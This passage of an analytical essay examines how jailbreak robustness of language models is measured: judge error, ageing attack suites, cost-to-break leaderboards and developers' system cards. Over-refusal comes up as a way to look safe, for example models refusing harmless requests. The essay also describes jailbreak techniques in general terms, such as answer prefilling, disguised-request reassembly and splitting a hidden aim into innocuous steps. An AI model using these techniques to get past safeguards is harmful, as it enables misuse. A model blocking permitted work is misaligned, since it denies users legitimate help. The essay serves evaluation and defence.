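The three large models that gave fewer unsafe responses under attack were Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, which implies an average close to zero for the five larger ones.

One explanation is that these models recognise published jailbreaks and refuse them, which would protect them only against familiar attacks. The models may also have given harmless answers to some disguised requests because they misunderstood them. This seems less likely for large models than for small ones, though Maple and colleagues don't rule it out. A judge that failed to decode a harmful encoded answer would count it as safe, which would produce the same pattern.

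Averaging probably contributes too. A model that refuses nine attacks completely and responds unsafely to the other two half the time has an average unsafe rate of about 9%, which is below the average baseline in this test. Maple and colleagues don't publish each model's results for each attack, so a negative gap could hide a serious weakness.

*Jailbreak Foundry* found a weakness of this kind in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had a Resilience Gap of only 3.3 points in the MLCommons test. The model's average ASR across 30 attacks was about 9%, and 15 of them never succeeded. But an attack that has the model reassemble a disguised request in steps succeeded 82% of the time, and one that presents the request as a report to analyse succeeded 51% of the time.

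Sampling error matters for the smaller gaps. Each model answered 264 plain requests, so a baseline of about 11% has a margin of error of roughly four points. The comparison should be somewhat more precise than that because both conditions used the same goals, but a gap of 3.3 points is still weak evidence that the attacks made any difference.

### How far to trust the MLCommons judge

Maple and colleagues compared the automated judge with human labels on 859 responses. The judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones.

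These error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses and 83.6% of unsafe ones would give any model an unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, even a perfectly safe one, yet the benchmark's reported rates were 11.08% and 18.65%. The labelled sample probably contained a much larger share of hard-to-score responses than the full test did. The judge checks for refusals first, and plain refusals are easy to score. The judge's error rates on the full test are therefore unknown, so the usual correction for judge error can't be used.

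Fairly small judging errors could still change the main result. Suppose the judge flags 84% of unsafe responses in both conditions, but also wrongly flags 2% of safe responses to plain requests and 8% of safe responses under attack. The true rates of unsafe responses would then be about 11% and 14%, and the Resilience Gap would be about three points instead of the reported 7.57. It is plausible that the judge wrongly flags more safe responses under attack, because answers to disguised requests are harder to judge. If the judge instead missed many unsafe encoded answers, the true gap would be larger than the reported one.

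The human labels also have limits. Nine people labelled a first set of 40 responses and agreed well on the final verdict, but one person labelled nearly all the rest. The labelled responses covered only 15 goals and left out two of the attacks.

Maple and colleagues suggest that relative grading offsets some of the judge's errors. They divide each model's unsafe rate by that of a reference model, and call the result "good" if it is between 0.5 and 1.5 and "poor" if it is 3 or more. Dividing cancels out missed unsafe responses if the judge misses the same share of them on every model, but it doesn't cancel out false alarms. If the reference model is unsafe 2% of the time and another model 8%, the true ratio is 4, which is "poor". A judge that catches every unsafe response but also flags 10% of safe ones would report rates of 11.8% and 17.2%, a ratio of about 1.46, and the second model would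 be graded "good".

### Why attack suites age

A suite starts to go out of date as soon as it is published, because developers can easily find its attacks and block them individually or include them in safety training. Chao and colleagues think this is probably why the popular template that worked for 90% of goals on Vicuna failed completely on OpenAI's models. Researchers also keep inventing attacks that the suite doesn't contain. A presentation of *Jailbreak Foundry* cites one collection of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024.

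The *Jailbreak Foundry* results for GPT-5.1 show that a suite of old attacks could miss a model's vulnerabilities. Two attacks from late 2023, one using nested fiction and the other a branching search, never succeeded, while two versions of an attack from October 2025 succeeded 90% and 94% of the time. Age doesn't fully explain these differences, because one attack from June 2025 also never succeeded and one from October 2024 succeeded 78% of the time.

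Training a model on published attacks is worthwhile because many real attackers will use them, but it makes the model's score a poor guide to how it handles other attacks. A public judge has a similar weakness, because a developer can train a model to produce responses that the judge accepts as safe. Maple and colleagues cite BenchRisk, a 2025 study of how benchmarks fail, which found that most public benchmarks stop being useful almost immediately.

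Falling scores are hard to interpret even between versions of the same benchmark. The average Resilience Gap was 19.8 points in version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark and 7.57 in version 1.0, but the models, goals, attacks and judge had all changed. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as evidence that models have become safer. Checking whether they have would require running the old models on the new test.

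### Secret attacks, fresh prompts and new attacks

MLCommons tries to slow the ageing of its attack suite by keeping parts of it secret. Maple and colleagues publish the classification of attacks, the scoring rules and the average results, but withhold the names of the attacks, the disguised prompts, the code and the judge's configuration. This makes it harder for developers to train on the test and avoids giving attackers a tested collection of jailbreaks.

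Because the test set is hidden, outsiders can't repeat the test or check it for mistakes. Maple and colleagues reserve the full records for auditors and approved researchers, and one MLCommons member organisation has reviewed the attack code, which is much less scrutiny than a public benchmark gets. Secrecy also gives the test limited protection, because the goals come from a public set of prompts and the attacks from existing methods. A developer who trains on all the well-known attacks will cover much of the hidden set without seeing it. Future versions will draw their goals from AILuminate's private prompts.

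Testers can also replace the prompts regularly. Maple and colleagues give the example of Jailbreak Distillation (2025), which generates new test prompts so that a model can't do well by having seen the old ones. Testers can publish the method and still keep each new set private until its release. But one set may be harder than the next, so they need to run some of the same models on both before comparing scores. Fresh prompts made with the same attacks also won't reveal a weakness to a new kind of attack.

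*Jailbreak Foundry* addresses that problem by adding new attacks quickly. One AI agent reads a paper and writes a specification of its attack, a second turns the specification into code, and a third checks the code against it line by line. The agents took 28 minutes per attack on average. All the attacks then run on the same goals with the same judge, and researchers can submit new ones to a public leaderboard.

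Across 30 attacks, the reproduced success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Individual results ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher, with a typical difference of 5.7 points. The average may look slightly better than it should, because the system tried an extra repair only when a reproduction fell more than 10 points short, and never when one came out too high. Without those repairs, the average would have been roughly 1.5 points below the published results.

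In a comparison of five attacks, the agents' versions had an average success rate of 66.5% when the agents worked from the paper alone and 86.3% when they could also read the original code. For one complicated attack, the difference was almost 49 percentage points. A failed reproduction can therefore make a model look safer than it is, particularly when the attack's inventors have not released their code.

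*Jailbreak Foundry*'s openness carries some risk, which its developers acknowledge. Software that quickly turns papers into working attacks could help attackers as well as testers. A malicious paper could also contain a prompt injection aimed at the agents that read it. The system can only add published attacks, so it would always be behind an attacker who keeps a discovery private. So far it covers only text attacks that don't need access to a model's internals.

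Adding attacks also makes scores from different versions hard to compare, since union coverage can only rise and old attacks that have stopped working pull the average down. *Jailbreak Foundry* describes plans to release numbered versions and rerun earlier tests. Rerunning tests will be difficult for commercial models that companies have since withdrawn.

These remedies work better together than separately. A public set of attacks lets anyone check the method, and a smaller secret set can show whether developers have trained on the public one. If a model does much better on the public attacks than on secret ones of similar difficulty, its public score is probably too high. To check that the two sets are similarly difficult, evaluators would need to run both on older models that could not have trained on either.

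### Models that refuse everything

A model that refuses every request has an ASR of 0% on any attack suite but is useless. Maple and colleagues write that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe." Milder versions of this problem are common because the easiest way to make a model refuse more harmful requests is to make it refuse more requests of every kind.

A defence can lower ASR without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose attacks succeed on 40% of goals, and a developer adds a filter that blocks 60% of all prompts at random. The one-shot ASR falls to 16%, but the filter blocks harmless requests just as often as harmful ones. Readers can only tell whether a defence does better than random blocking if the tester also reports how many harmless requests it blocks.

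JailbreakBench includes 100 harmless requests, each on the same subject as one of its harmful goals. A harmful goal might ask for a business plan for a fake charity, while the matching harmless request asks about businesses that have misused charitable donations. A model that reacts only to suspicious words will refuse both. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, compared with 9% for Vicuna, so some of Llama 2's apparent robustness probably came from refusing requests that merely sounded sensitive.

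Chao and colleagues intended this as a quick check for extreme cases. They flag a model or defence only if it refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests, so one that refused 85% would pass. Some of the requests are borderline, and companies may reasonably disagree about whether to answer them. The requests are deliberately close to harmful subjects, so a model would refuse a much smaller share of requests in ordinary use.

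Training image classifiers to resist attacks also involves a trade-off, since it tends to make them less accurate on normal images. RobustBench lists each robust classifier's accuracy on normal images, but not that of a comparable classifier without this training. *VanillaBench* adds those figures and finds that the gap in accuracy has narrowed over the years but is still substantial, especially on harder sets of images.

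Testing a model with plain harmless requests doesn't show whether it refuses requests because of their format. In the *Jailbreak Foundry* tests, attacks that put the request into code, a database query or another formal structure succeeded 65% of the time on GPT-5.1 but only 2% of the time on gpt-oss-120b. *Jailbreak Foundry* suggests that commercial assistants have to handle structured requests reliably, which attackers can exploit, whereas OpenAI could tune an open research model to be more cautious. If that is right, gpt-oss-120b might also refuse some legitimate requests that contain code. A tester could check this by putting harmless requests into the same formats. Maple and colleagues say that in future work they may test separately for refusals triggered by a request looking like a jailbreak.

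## Can the cost of breaking a model replace the success rate?

A success rate counts all attempts equally, although some cost an attacker far more than others. An alternative is to report how much an attacker has to spend to break the model. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker who keeps trying until one works will spend $c/p$ on average.

Suppose one attack works 10% of the time at $5 an attempt, and another works 1% of the time at 10 cents an attempt. On average, a success costs $50 with the first and $10 with the second, so the attack with the lower success rate is cheaper. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) take this approach from older branches of computer security, which rate a system by its "work factor", the computing effort needed to break it. They argue that a defender only needs to make breaking the model expensive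 enough to deter realistic attackers, not impossible.

The cost still depends on the success rate, so the choice of attacks, goals and judge affects it too.

### How FAR.AI compared four models

In July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard*, which estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for four commercial models. It covers five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber attacks.

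FAR.AI collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 are core strategies that can carry a harmful request on their own, for example by placing it in a fictional document. The others add features such as a persona, an encoding or a scripted follow-up message to a core strategy. Together they allow more than $10^8$ valid combinations, which FAR.AI calls variants.

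FAR.AI tested 1,500 variants. Software drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500 without tailoring them to any model or domain. Both groups covered the 23 core strategies about evenly.

There were 360 goals, 72 in each domain. Half are technical requests, which outside experts reviewed to make sure that they had little innocent use. The other half are less technical but plainly harmful. Running every variant on every goal would have taken 540,000 conversations per model, so FAR.AI used a three-stage screen:

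| Stage | Goals per domain | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

A variant that passes all three stages in a domain counts as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The totals below count each variant once, even if it works in several domains.

| Model | Random variants | Expert-guided variants | Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
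|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | None found; estimated lower bound about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | None found; estimated lower bound about $14,000 |

FAR.AI ran the first stage on Fable 5 and Sol with less reasoning than it used for the other two models. FAR.AI expects less reasoning to make a model easier to jailbreak, so the setting probably doesn't explain why Fable 5 and Sol did better. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks either.

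### From successes to dollars

The $58 and $278 are simple averages. FAR.AI divided what it spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one, and has to check that it works reliably. An appendix therefore estimates the cost for an attacker who takes variants in random order, tries each on eight goals, and runs a longer test on those that succeed at least half the time:

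$$\text{cost}=\bar c\,\big[8+\bar s\,(103-8)\big]\cdot\frac{|V|}{\sum_v s_v q_v}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{ind}}}{N_{\text{eff}}}$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average price of an attempt, $s_v$ is the chance that variant $v$ passes the short test, and $\bar s$ is the average of $s_v$ across variants. The longer test takes 103 attempts, enough to distinguish true success rates of 85% and 75% with reasonable confidence. The chance that variant $v$ passes this test is $q_v$. The bracket is therefore the average number of attempts per variant. The fraction after it is the expected number of variants the attacker tries, where $|V|$ is the number in the pool.

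The last fraction is the effective number of successful variants before discounting for shared building blocks, divided by the effective number after. It equals 1 if the variants are all distinct and rises if many are near-copies.

Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents and one variant in ten passes the short test. The attacker then makes an average of 17.5 attempts per variant, which costs 35 cents. If one variant in 50 passes both tests, the search costs $17.50, and a redundancy factor of 2 raises the estimate to $35.

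The redundancy factor is questionable. FAR.AI argues that one cluster of similar jailbreaks is harder to find than many scattered ones, but an attacker who draws variants at random is just as likely to hit one of ten near-copies as one of ten unrelated jailbreaks. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block all the near-copies with one fix.

The appendix also gives the cost for an attacker who skips the short test and runs the full one on every variant:

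| Domain | Grok 4.5, with short test | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with short test | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | None found | None found | None found | None found |

A sensible testing routine makes the same jailbreaks roughly five to eleven times cheaper to find, so the dollar figures depend on the attacker's method as well as the model. The ranking of models is more stable. When FAR.AI varied the settings of its formula, Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini.

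The public cost figures need careful reading. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the launch announcement, gives a cost of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, but the appendix gives $206. The announcement also describes $58 as enough to get harmful information from Grok in every domain tested. But according to the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

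### Random draws and an expert's choices

The expert-guided variants were about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal jailbreaks for Grok, and about 26 times as likely for Gemini. At those rates, an attacker would need an average of 56 random draws to find a universal jailbreak for Gemini, but about two from the expert's list. The headline costs are based on random search, so they are too high for an attacker with that expert's experience, at least if the expert's time is free.

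The difference between Grok and Gemini also depended on how the variants were chosen. Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks under random search, but only 1.7 times as many under expert guidance.

The ranking of the weak points changed much less. FAR.AI calculated the average ASR for each of the ten combinations of these two models and the five domains. The rankings from the two searches had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Stronger selection seems to have raised the success rates while largely keeping the order. If that holds generally, a developer could use a low-effort random search to find which domains need the most work, but not to measure how badly a skilled attacker could exploit them.

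The evidence for this is limited to ten data points from two models, and both searches used the same building blocks. The order of the models can change with the kind of attack. In He and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 was easier to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro with a branching search but harder by rewriting the request inside a scenario.

### What no successes in 1,000 draws can rule out

The random search found nothing that worked on Fable 5 or Sol, but it covered only a tiny part of the possible combinations. If a share $p$ of all variants were universal jailbreaks, the chance of drawing none in 1,000 would be $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

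$$p=1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx 0.3\%$$

A tester can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the variants are universal jailbreaks. With $10^8$ variants, up to about 300,000 could still be universal jailbreaks.

This calculation assumes that FAR.AI drew a simple random sample of all the variants and that its test missed no successes. FAR.AI instead spread the sample evenly over the core strategies, with about 43 draws for each. Finding no successes in 43 draws is compatible with a true success rate of up to 6.7% for that strategy. If one strategy accounted for half of all valid combinations, the sample could have missed more than three million universal jailbreaks.

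The failure of all 500 expert-guided variants is more reassuring than the failure of the random ones. Nearly half of the expert-guided variants worked on Gemini, so they were a much harder test than 500 random variants would have been, although they still reflect one person's habits.

FAR.AI used the same reasoning to estimate that a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or Sol would cost at least $14,200 to find. The estimate assumes that three in 1,000 variants succeed, which is about the highest rate consistent with zero successes in 1,000 at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker would need to try 333 variants on average.

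This figure is a lower bound on the *average* cost, although FAR.AI describes it as the least an attacker will have to spend. At a success rate of 0.3%, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding a universal jailbreak within 100 draws, for about $4,300, and a 63% chance of finding one before spending $14,200.

The bound may also be too high for an attacker who uses the short test. FAR.AI gives about the same figure with and without that test, but if nearly every variant failed after eight attempts instead of 103, the formula would give only about $1,100. FAR.AI also uses $14,200 for every combination of model and domain with no successes, including biology on Grok, although the price of an attempt depends on the model. The claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold is therefore less certain than the ranking.

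### Jailbreaks that the evaluator missed

FAR.AI's automated evaluator wrongly flagged only 2.3% of harmless responses, but it missed 23.6% of the responses that people labelled as jailbreaks.

These misses make the 75% threshold much stricter than it looks. If they were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 80% of goals would score a little over 60% and fail. To score 75%, it would have to work on about 98% of them. The short first stage would also reject some jailbreaks. A variant that truly worked on 75% of goals would pass that stage 97% of the time with a perfect evaluator, but only about 78% of the time with this one.

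The problem is worst in biology, where the evaluator missed a third of real jailbreaks. Even a variant that worked on every biology goal would be expected to score only about 67%. This may partly explain why none of the four models had a universal jailbreak in biology, but not fully, because FAR.AI found ten on the older Grok 4.3. Misses are probably concentrated among partial or vague answers, which the best jailbreaks produce less often. The biology miss rate also comes from only 60 responses.

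The overall miss rate could be higher than 23.6%. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini, FAR.AI chose roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses, and people found that 28% of the unflagged ones were real jailbreaks. If most responses in the full test were unflagged, and a similar share of them were real jailbreaks, the evaluator would have missed a larger share of the real jailbreaks.

FAR.AI argues that its evaluator's misses don't affect comparisons between models, and the miss rates for Grok 4.3 and Gemini were similar, at 23.0% and 24.7%. There is no miss rate for the strongest models, because FAR.AI found no real jailbreaks in the 200 responses it checked from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. That is some evidence that jailbreaks of these models were rare, but it doesn't show how well the evaluator would detect one. If the whole procedure detected only half of the universal jailbreaks it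 tried, the bound for Fable 5 and Sol would double to 0.6%, or 600,000 variants.

### What the price leaves out

The leaderboard uses only static attacks. FAR.AI left out methods that search against a live target because running them for so many goals and variants would have been too expensive. It acknowledges that these methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. The price is therefore least informative for the models that appear safest. AISI's experts, whose work is usually measured in hours, found universal jailbreaks for both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Ten hours of that work at $300 an hour would cost $3,000, well below $14,200.

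The estimated price may be too low for attackers who don't already have FAR.AI's software. It leaves out the cost of building that software, as well as the attacker's time and any accounts the provider closes. FAR.AI presents the figures as a comparison of how hard jailbreaks are to find, not as a market price. The figures also depend on what companies charge for their models. If a company halved its prices, the estimated cost of jailbreaking its model would halve too, even if its safeguards stayed the same.

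The cost of finding a jailbreak is also a poor guide to the cost of using it, because anyone who already has a reusable jailbreak can skip the search. In a separate test in November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that Kimi complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When they started its answer with the same short text every time, it complied with up to 99.4%.

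The price also doesn't show what an attacker gains. FAR.AI checked that responses were specific and relevant, but not that they were accurate. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed rating jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to deploy. A dollar figure is mainly relevant to ease of deployment.

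The price of breaking a model, like a success rate, should be reported alongside how often harmless requests are refused. Fable 5's service rightly blocked all of FAR.AI's plain harmful requests before the model generated an answer. But a service that blocked every request, including harmless ones, would have an infinite price because no attack could succeed.

### A minimum standard for the weakest model

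Attackers can choose between models, so the risk to the public often depends on the cost of jailbreaking the cheapest one that is capable enough. If a model that costs $58 to jailbreak can give the same help as one that costs $14,000, the second model's safeguards mostly send attackers to the first. This is a good reason to test competing models with the same attacks, which developers' own reports rarely do.

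FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard to set a common baseline. Under version 1.0, no known or easily discovered jailbreak built from the listed techniques should reliably produce practical help with the five kinds of attack. To meet the standard, FAR.AI recommends monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals, filtering both requests and responses, and training the model to prioritise developers' instructions over users'. FAR.AI considers the standard achievable because other companies already use such defences.

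FAR.AI says that failing shows a model's safeguards fall short of the best current practice, but passing does not make the model secure. This seems a sensible way to use a test of known static attacks. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. Developers would then have a strong reason to train on the listed techniques, so testers would need to keep adding new ones.

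### Measuring computation instead of money

Ehghaghi and colleagues count the arithmetic operations an attack needs, so their measure doesn't depend on changing prices. A model with $N$ parameters uses roughly $2NL$ operations to process $L$ tokens. They add up the operations used by the target, the judge and, where the attack uses them, gradient calculations or a second model that rewrites prompts. Comparing attacks at an equal number of target calls would hide differences in computation. For example, a single step of their gradient-based attack evaluates 128 candidate strings.

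They tested three attacks on ten open models with up to 8 billion parameters, allowing at most ten steps per goal. Their main measure is the average computation used by the time an attack has succeeded on half the goals. The table shows HarmBench results for two sizes of Qwen2.5, with computation in trillions of operations.

| Attack | 0.5B model, ASR | 0.5B model, computation | 7B model, ASR | 7B model, computation |
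|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of known templates | 99% | 8.2 | 94% | 22.8 |
| Refinement by a second model | 99% | 15.5 | 97% | 38.9 |
| Gradient-based search | 99% | 20.0 | 73% | 399.7 |

On the 7B model, templates and refinement had similar success rates, but templates needed about 40% less computation to reach half the goals. The gradient-based search needed almost 18 times as much as templates did.

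Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models are much better protected against gradient-based attacks, whose cost rose twentyfold from the smaller model to the larger one. However, the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each attack step takes far more compute whether or not the model is harder to jailbreak. This probably explains most of the increase. The fall in attack success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model is more resistant.

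An attacker can also avoid much of the cost by searching for attack strings on a smaller model. Strings found on the 0.5B model succeeded on 15% of goals against the newer Qwen3 8B. Further searching on the small model brought little improvement.

None of these amounts would deter a real attacker. A full gradient-based run over 200 goals took three to ten hours on one graphics card, or about one to three minutes per goal. The study is more useful as a demonstration of the method. However, the method is hard to apply to commercial models because it requires the number of parameters, which companies often keep secret.

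Success rates are easier to produce for many models. FAR.AI's July results predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, but Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers both, among 54 models tested for chemical misuse. It puts the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards at 1.4% for Astra and 5.7% for Neon. If every attempt were equally likely to work, an attacker would need on average about 71 attempts for Astra and 18 for Neon. Multiplying those numbers by the price of an attempt gives a rough cost. Working back from a cost to a success rate also requires knowing that price.

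Reporting success rates at several computation budgets shows both how often an attack succeeds and how much computation it needs. Ehghaghi and colleagues plot success against computation for Qwen3 4B and a version with extra safety training. When a second model refined the attacks, the original was more robust at low budgets and the safety-trained version was more robust at higher ones. Under the gradient-based attack, the safety-trained version did worse at every budget. By the end, the attack had succeeded on 67% of goals against that version, compared with 36% against the original, perhaps because the safety training used only natural-language attacks.

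## What do developers and official bodies disclose about the attacks they use?

Success rates and costs depend on choices that outside readers can see only if the tester reports them. Developers mostly report these choices in a system card or model card, a document that describes a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The cards vary in detail. In 2025 the AI governance expert Kevin Bankston told Fortune that Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was late and "meager", and lacked results from tests of whether the model can be tricked into giving dangerous answers.

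### Six tests of one model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the September predecessors of the current 5.2 models, describes many tests with very different attackers. In the table, "not stated" means that this card omits the detail. Earlier cards may include some of the missing details, because Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs reused older tasks.

| Test | Attacker | Goals and attempts | Judge | Production safeguards | Result |
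|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated hacking test | Adaptive model without safety training | Number of tasks not stated; up to 400 calls; eight runs per model | Automated check of what the attacker achieved | On | "Comparably robust" to Fable 5 (chart) |
| Trajectory Labs | Red-teamers, about 74 hours | Number of tasks not stated; over 6,500 requests | Review of transcripts | On | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone; no universal jailbreak |
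| 10a Labs | Automated and manual prompts, types not stated | Number of goals not stated; over 6,700 prompts | Not stated | On | No output that could be weaponised |
| Gray Swan, chat questions | Automated attacker trained on many strategies | 200 questions; attempts not stated | Not stated | On | Useful answers to 2 questions |
| Harmful requests in one turn | No adaptive attacker | Number not stated; 16 policy areas, seven languages | Strict grading, type of judge not stated | Off | 94.67% of responses harmless |
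| Malicious coding requests | No adaptive attacker | 61 requests, ten runs each | Not stated | Off | 90.3% refused |

Anthropic's automated hacking test has the clearest account of attack strength. The attacker can see when the safeguards block a request, go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. An automated check determines whether the attacker achieved the goal, such as encrypting the files on a test machine, so a fluent but useless answer doesn't count. Anthropic changed some of the tasks for this card but reran three older models on the new version, which makes the comparison between models fairer.

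Anthropic doesn't explain in the card's text how it combines the eight runs. It says it ran eight to get tighter error bars, which suggests that it averages them. Counting a task as broken if any of the eight runs succeeded could give a much higher figure than averaging would.

The malicious coding requests were refused in 90.3% of 610 runs, so about 59 runs did not end in a refusal. It isn't clear how those runs were spread across the 61 requests. They could have come from as few as six requests or as many as 59, so the best-of-10 ASR could be anywhere from about 10% to 97%.

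### How safeguards change the score

Anthropic ran the harmful requests in two settings, both without its production classifiers. When Fable 5.1 had no system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every conversation), 5.33% of its responses were harmful. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer chatbot, the figure was 0.47%, about one-eleventh as high. Fable 5.1 did worse than Claude Opus 5 without a system prompt but better when both models had one.

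Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests when Anthropic tested it with no system prompt and with the classifiers off. The outside testers who failed to get a working exploit faced the classifiers, so the two results come from different setups and should not be paired. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers still block some legitimate security work.

A test with the safeguards on may measure more than one model. In Anthropic's prompt injection tests of Fable 5.1, a classifier that blocks a request can pass it to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. The score then reflects what a user would experience, but some of the answers it counts come from Opus 4.8.

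Anthropic made its classifiers less restrictive in Fable 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that they blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1's did, while Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. Both could be true if most of the requests no longer blocked had been false alarms. To check, a reader would need both versions' results against the same attacks with the same budget, including attacks adapted to the new classifiers.

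### Eleven breaks, four or none

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1's safeguards, but a review of the transcripts found that none were actual breaks. In one, the model had found and fixed a vulnerability, which Anthropic's policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had hidden their overall aim and split the job into individually acceptable requests. Six of those sessions produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one only with help from a second, less capable model.

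The count is therefore zero if Fable 5.1 has to produce the exploit alone, and four if it only has to contribute. A real attacker can use two models, which is a reason to prefer the second count. Anthropic replies that it expects less capable models to do about as well without Fable 5.1, though it does not present a test result for this. If it is right, Fable 5.1 added little. Trajectory Labs could test Anthropic's expectation by giving the same people the same tasks with only the weaker model.

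Anthropic also reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. Its draft scale rates jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily someone could find them. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is severe on all four criteria. A universal jailbreak that only experts can find might not qualify, so Anthropic's statement is compatible with AISI having found one for Fable 5. The card gives no numerical cut-offs for these criteria. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about Mythos 5.2's biological tests, asking what score would have crossed Anthropic's next threshold.

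### What other developers report

xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a static test. xAI uses an internal set of single-turn jailbreak templates and measures whether they make the model answer requests that it would previously have refused. This isolates the effect of the jailbreak, but it can make the total exposure look smaller. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 harmful requests when asked plainly, and a jailbreak gets answers to eight of the other 80. The jailbreak's success rate is 10%, but an attacker who uses both methods gets 28 answers.

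xAI also gave outside testers an early version of Grok 4.20. Their findings apply to the released model only if later training didn't change how it responds to attacks.

The safety results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* come from automated evaluations, which the company notes are not red teaming. It reports the results as percentage-point changes from an earlier model, so an improvement of two points could mean that unsafe responses fell from 3% to 1% or from 40% to 38%.

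OpenAI bases its claim that GPT-6 Astra is more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol on offline tests and on jailbreak testing by staff and outsiders. It says the improvement extends to longer tasks, where a model has more opportunities to go wrong.

### Two refusal rates that look alike

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak evaluations, and Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious coding requests in Anthropic's test. Both tests concern hacking and both models are recent and leading, so a reader might conclude that the models are about equally robust.

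The main problem with this comparison is that OpenAI's evaluations use jailbreaks, whereas Anthropic describes its 61 prompts only as violations of its usage policy. A jailbreak can greatly change the result, as Galisai and colleagues found when they tested literary rewrites. If the two sets of goals were otherwise equally hard, similar refusal rates would suggest that Astra is the more robust model.

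The goals in Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests may not be equally hard. Anthropic's test includes requests for malware and for software that monitors people without their consent, and the model has coding tools and the instructions that come with Anthropic's coding product. OpenAI may have chosen different kinds of request, or jailbreaks that it already knew how to resist. The two companies may also draw the line between refusing and partly helping in different places. Separating these effects would require testing both models on both sets.

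Both figures leave out some of the defenses an attacker would face. Anthropic ran its test without the classifiers that protect Fable 5.1. OpenAI attributes the 91.5% to training Astra itself to refuse, and describes its classifiers as a separate layer.

This also complicates the comparison with the 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Compliance fell almost fivefold, from 41% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra, which is good evidence of progress if OpenAI used the same prompts for both models and hadn't trained Astra on similar ones. But OpenAI says its main improvements for GPT-5.6 were in the surrounding system. If the evaluation counted only the model's own refusals, the 59% would understate Sol's full protection.

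### How official evaluators describe their attacks

Government institutes usually report the type of attack and the result, but not the prompts. AISI also reports how many hours experts spent and how it defines a strong universal jailbreak, so readers can estimate how much effort the attack took.

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used what it called a common jailbreaking technique. The American models in the comparison responded to 8%.

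Small judging errors can't explain a gap of 86 points, which shows that an attacker needed little skill to get past DeepSeek's safeguards. The American models' 8% is much harder to interpret, because their developers may have trained them against common techniques, and AISI has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested. CAISI's result is therefore better evidence that DeepSeek's model was weak than that the American models were strong. The models CAISI tested are also now more than a year old.

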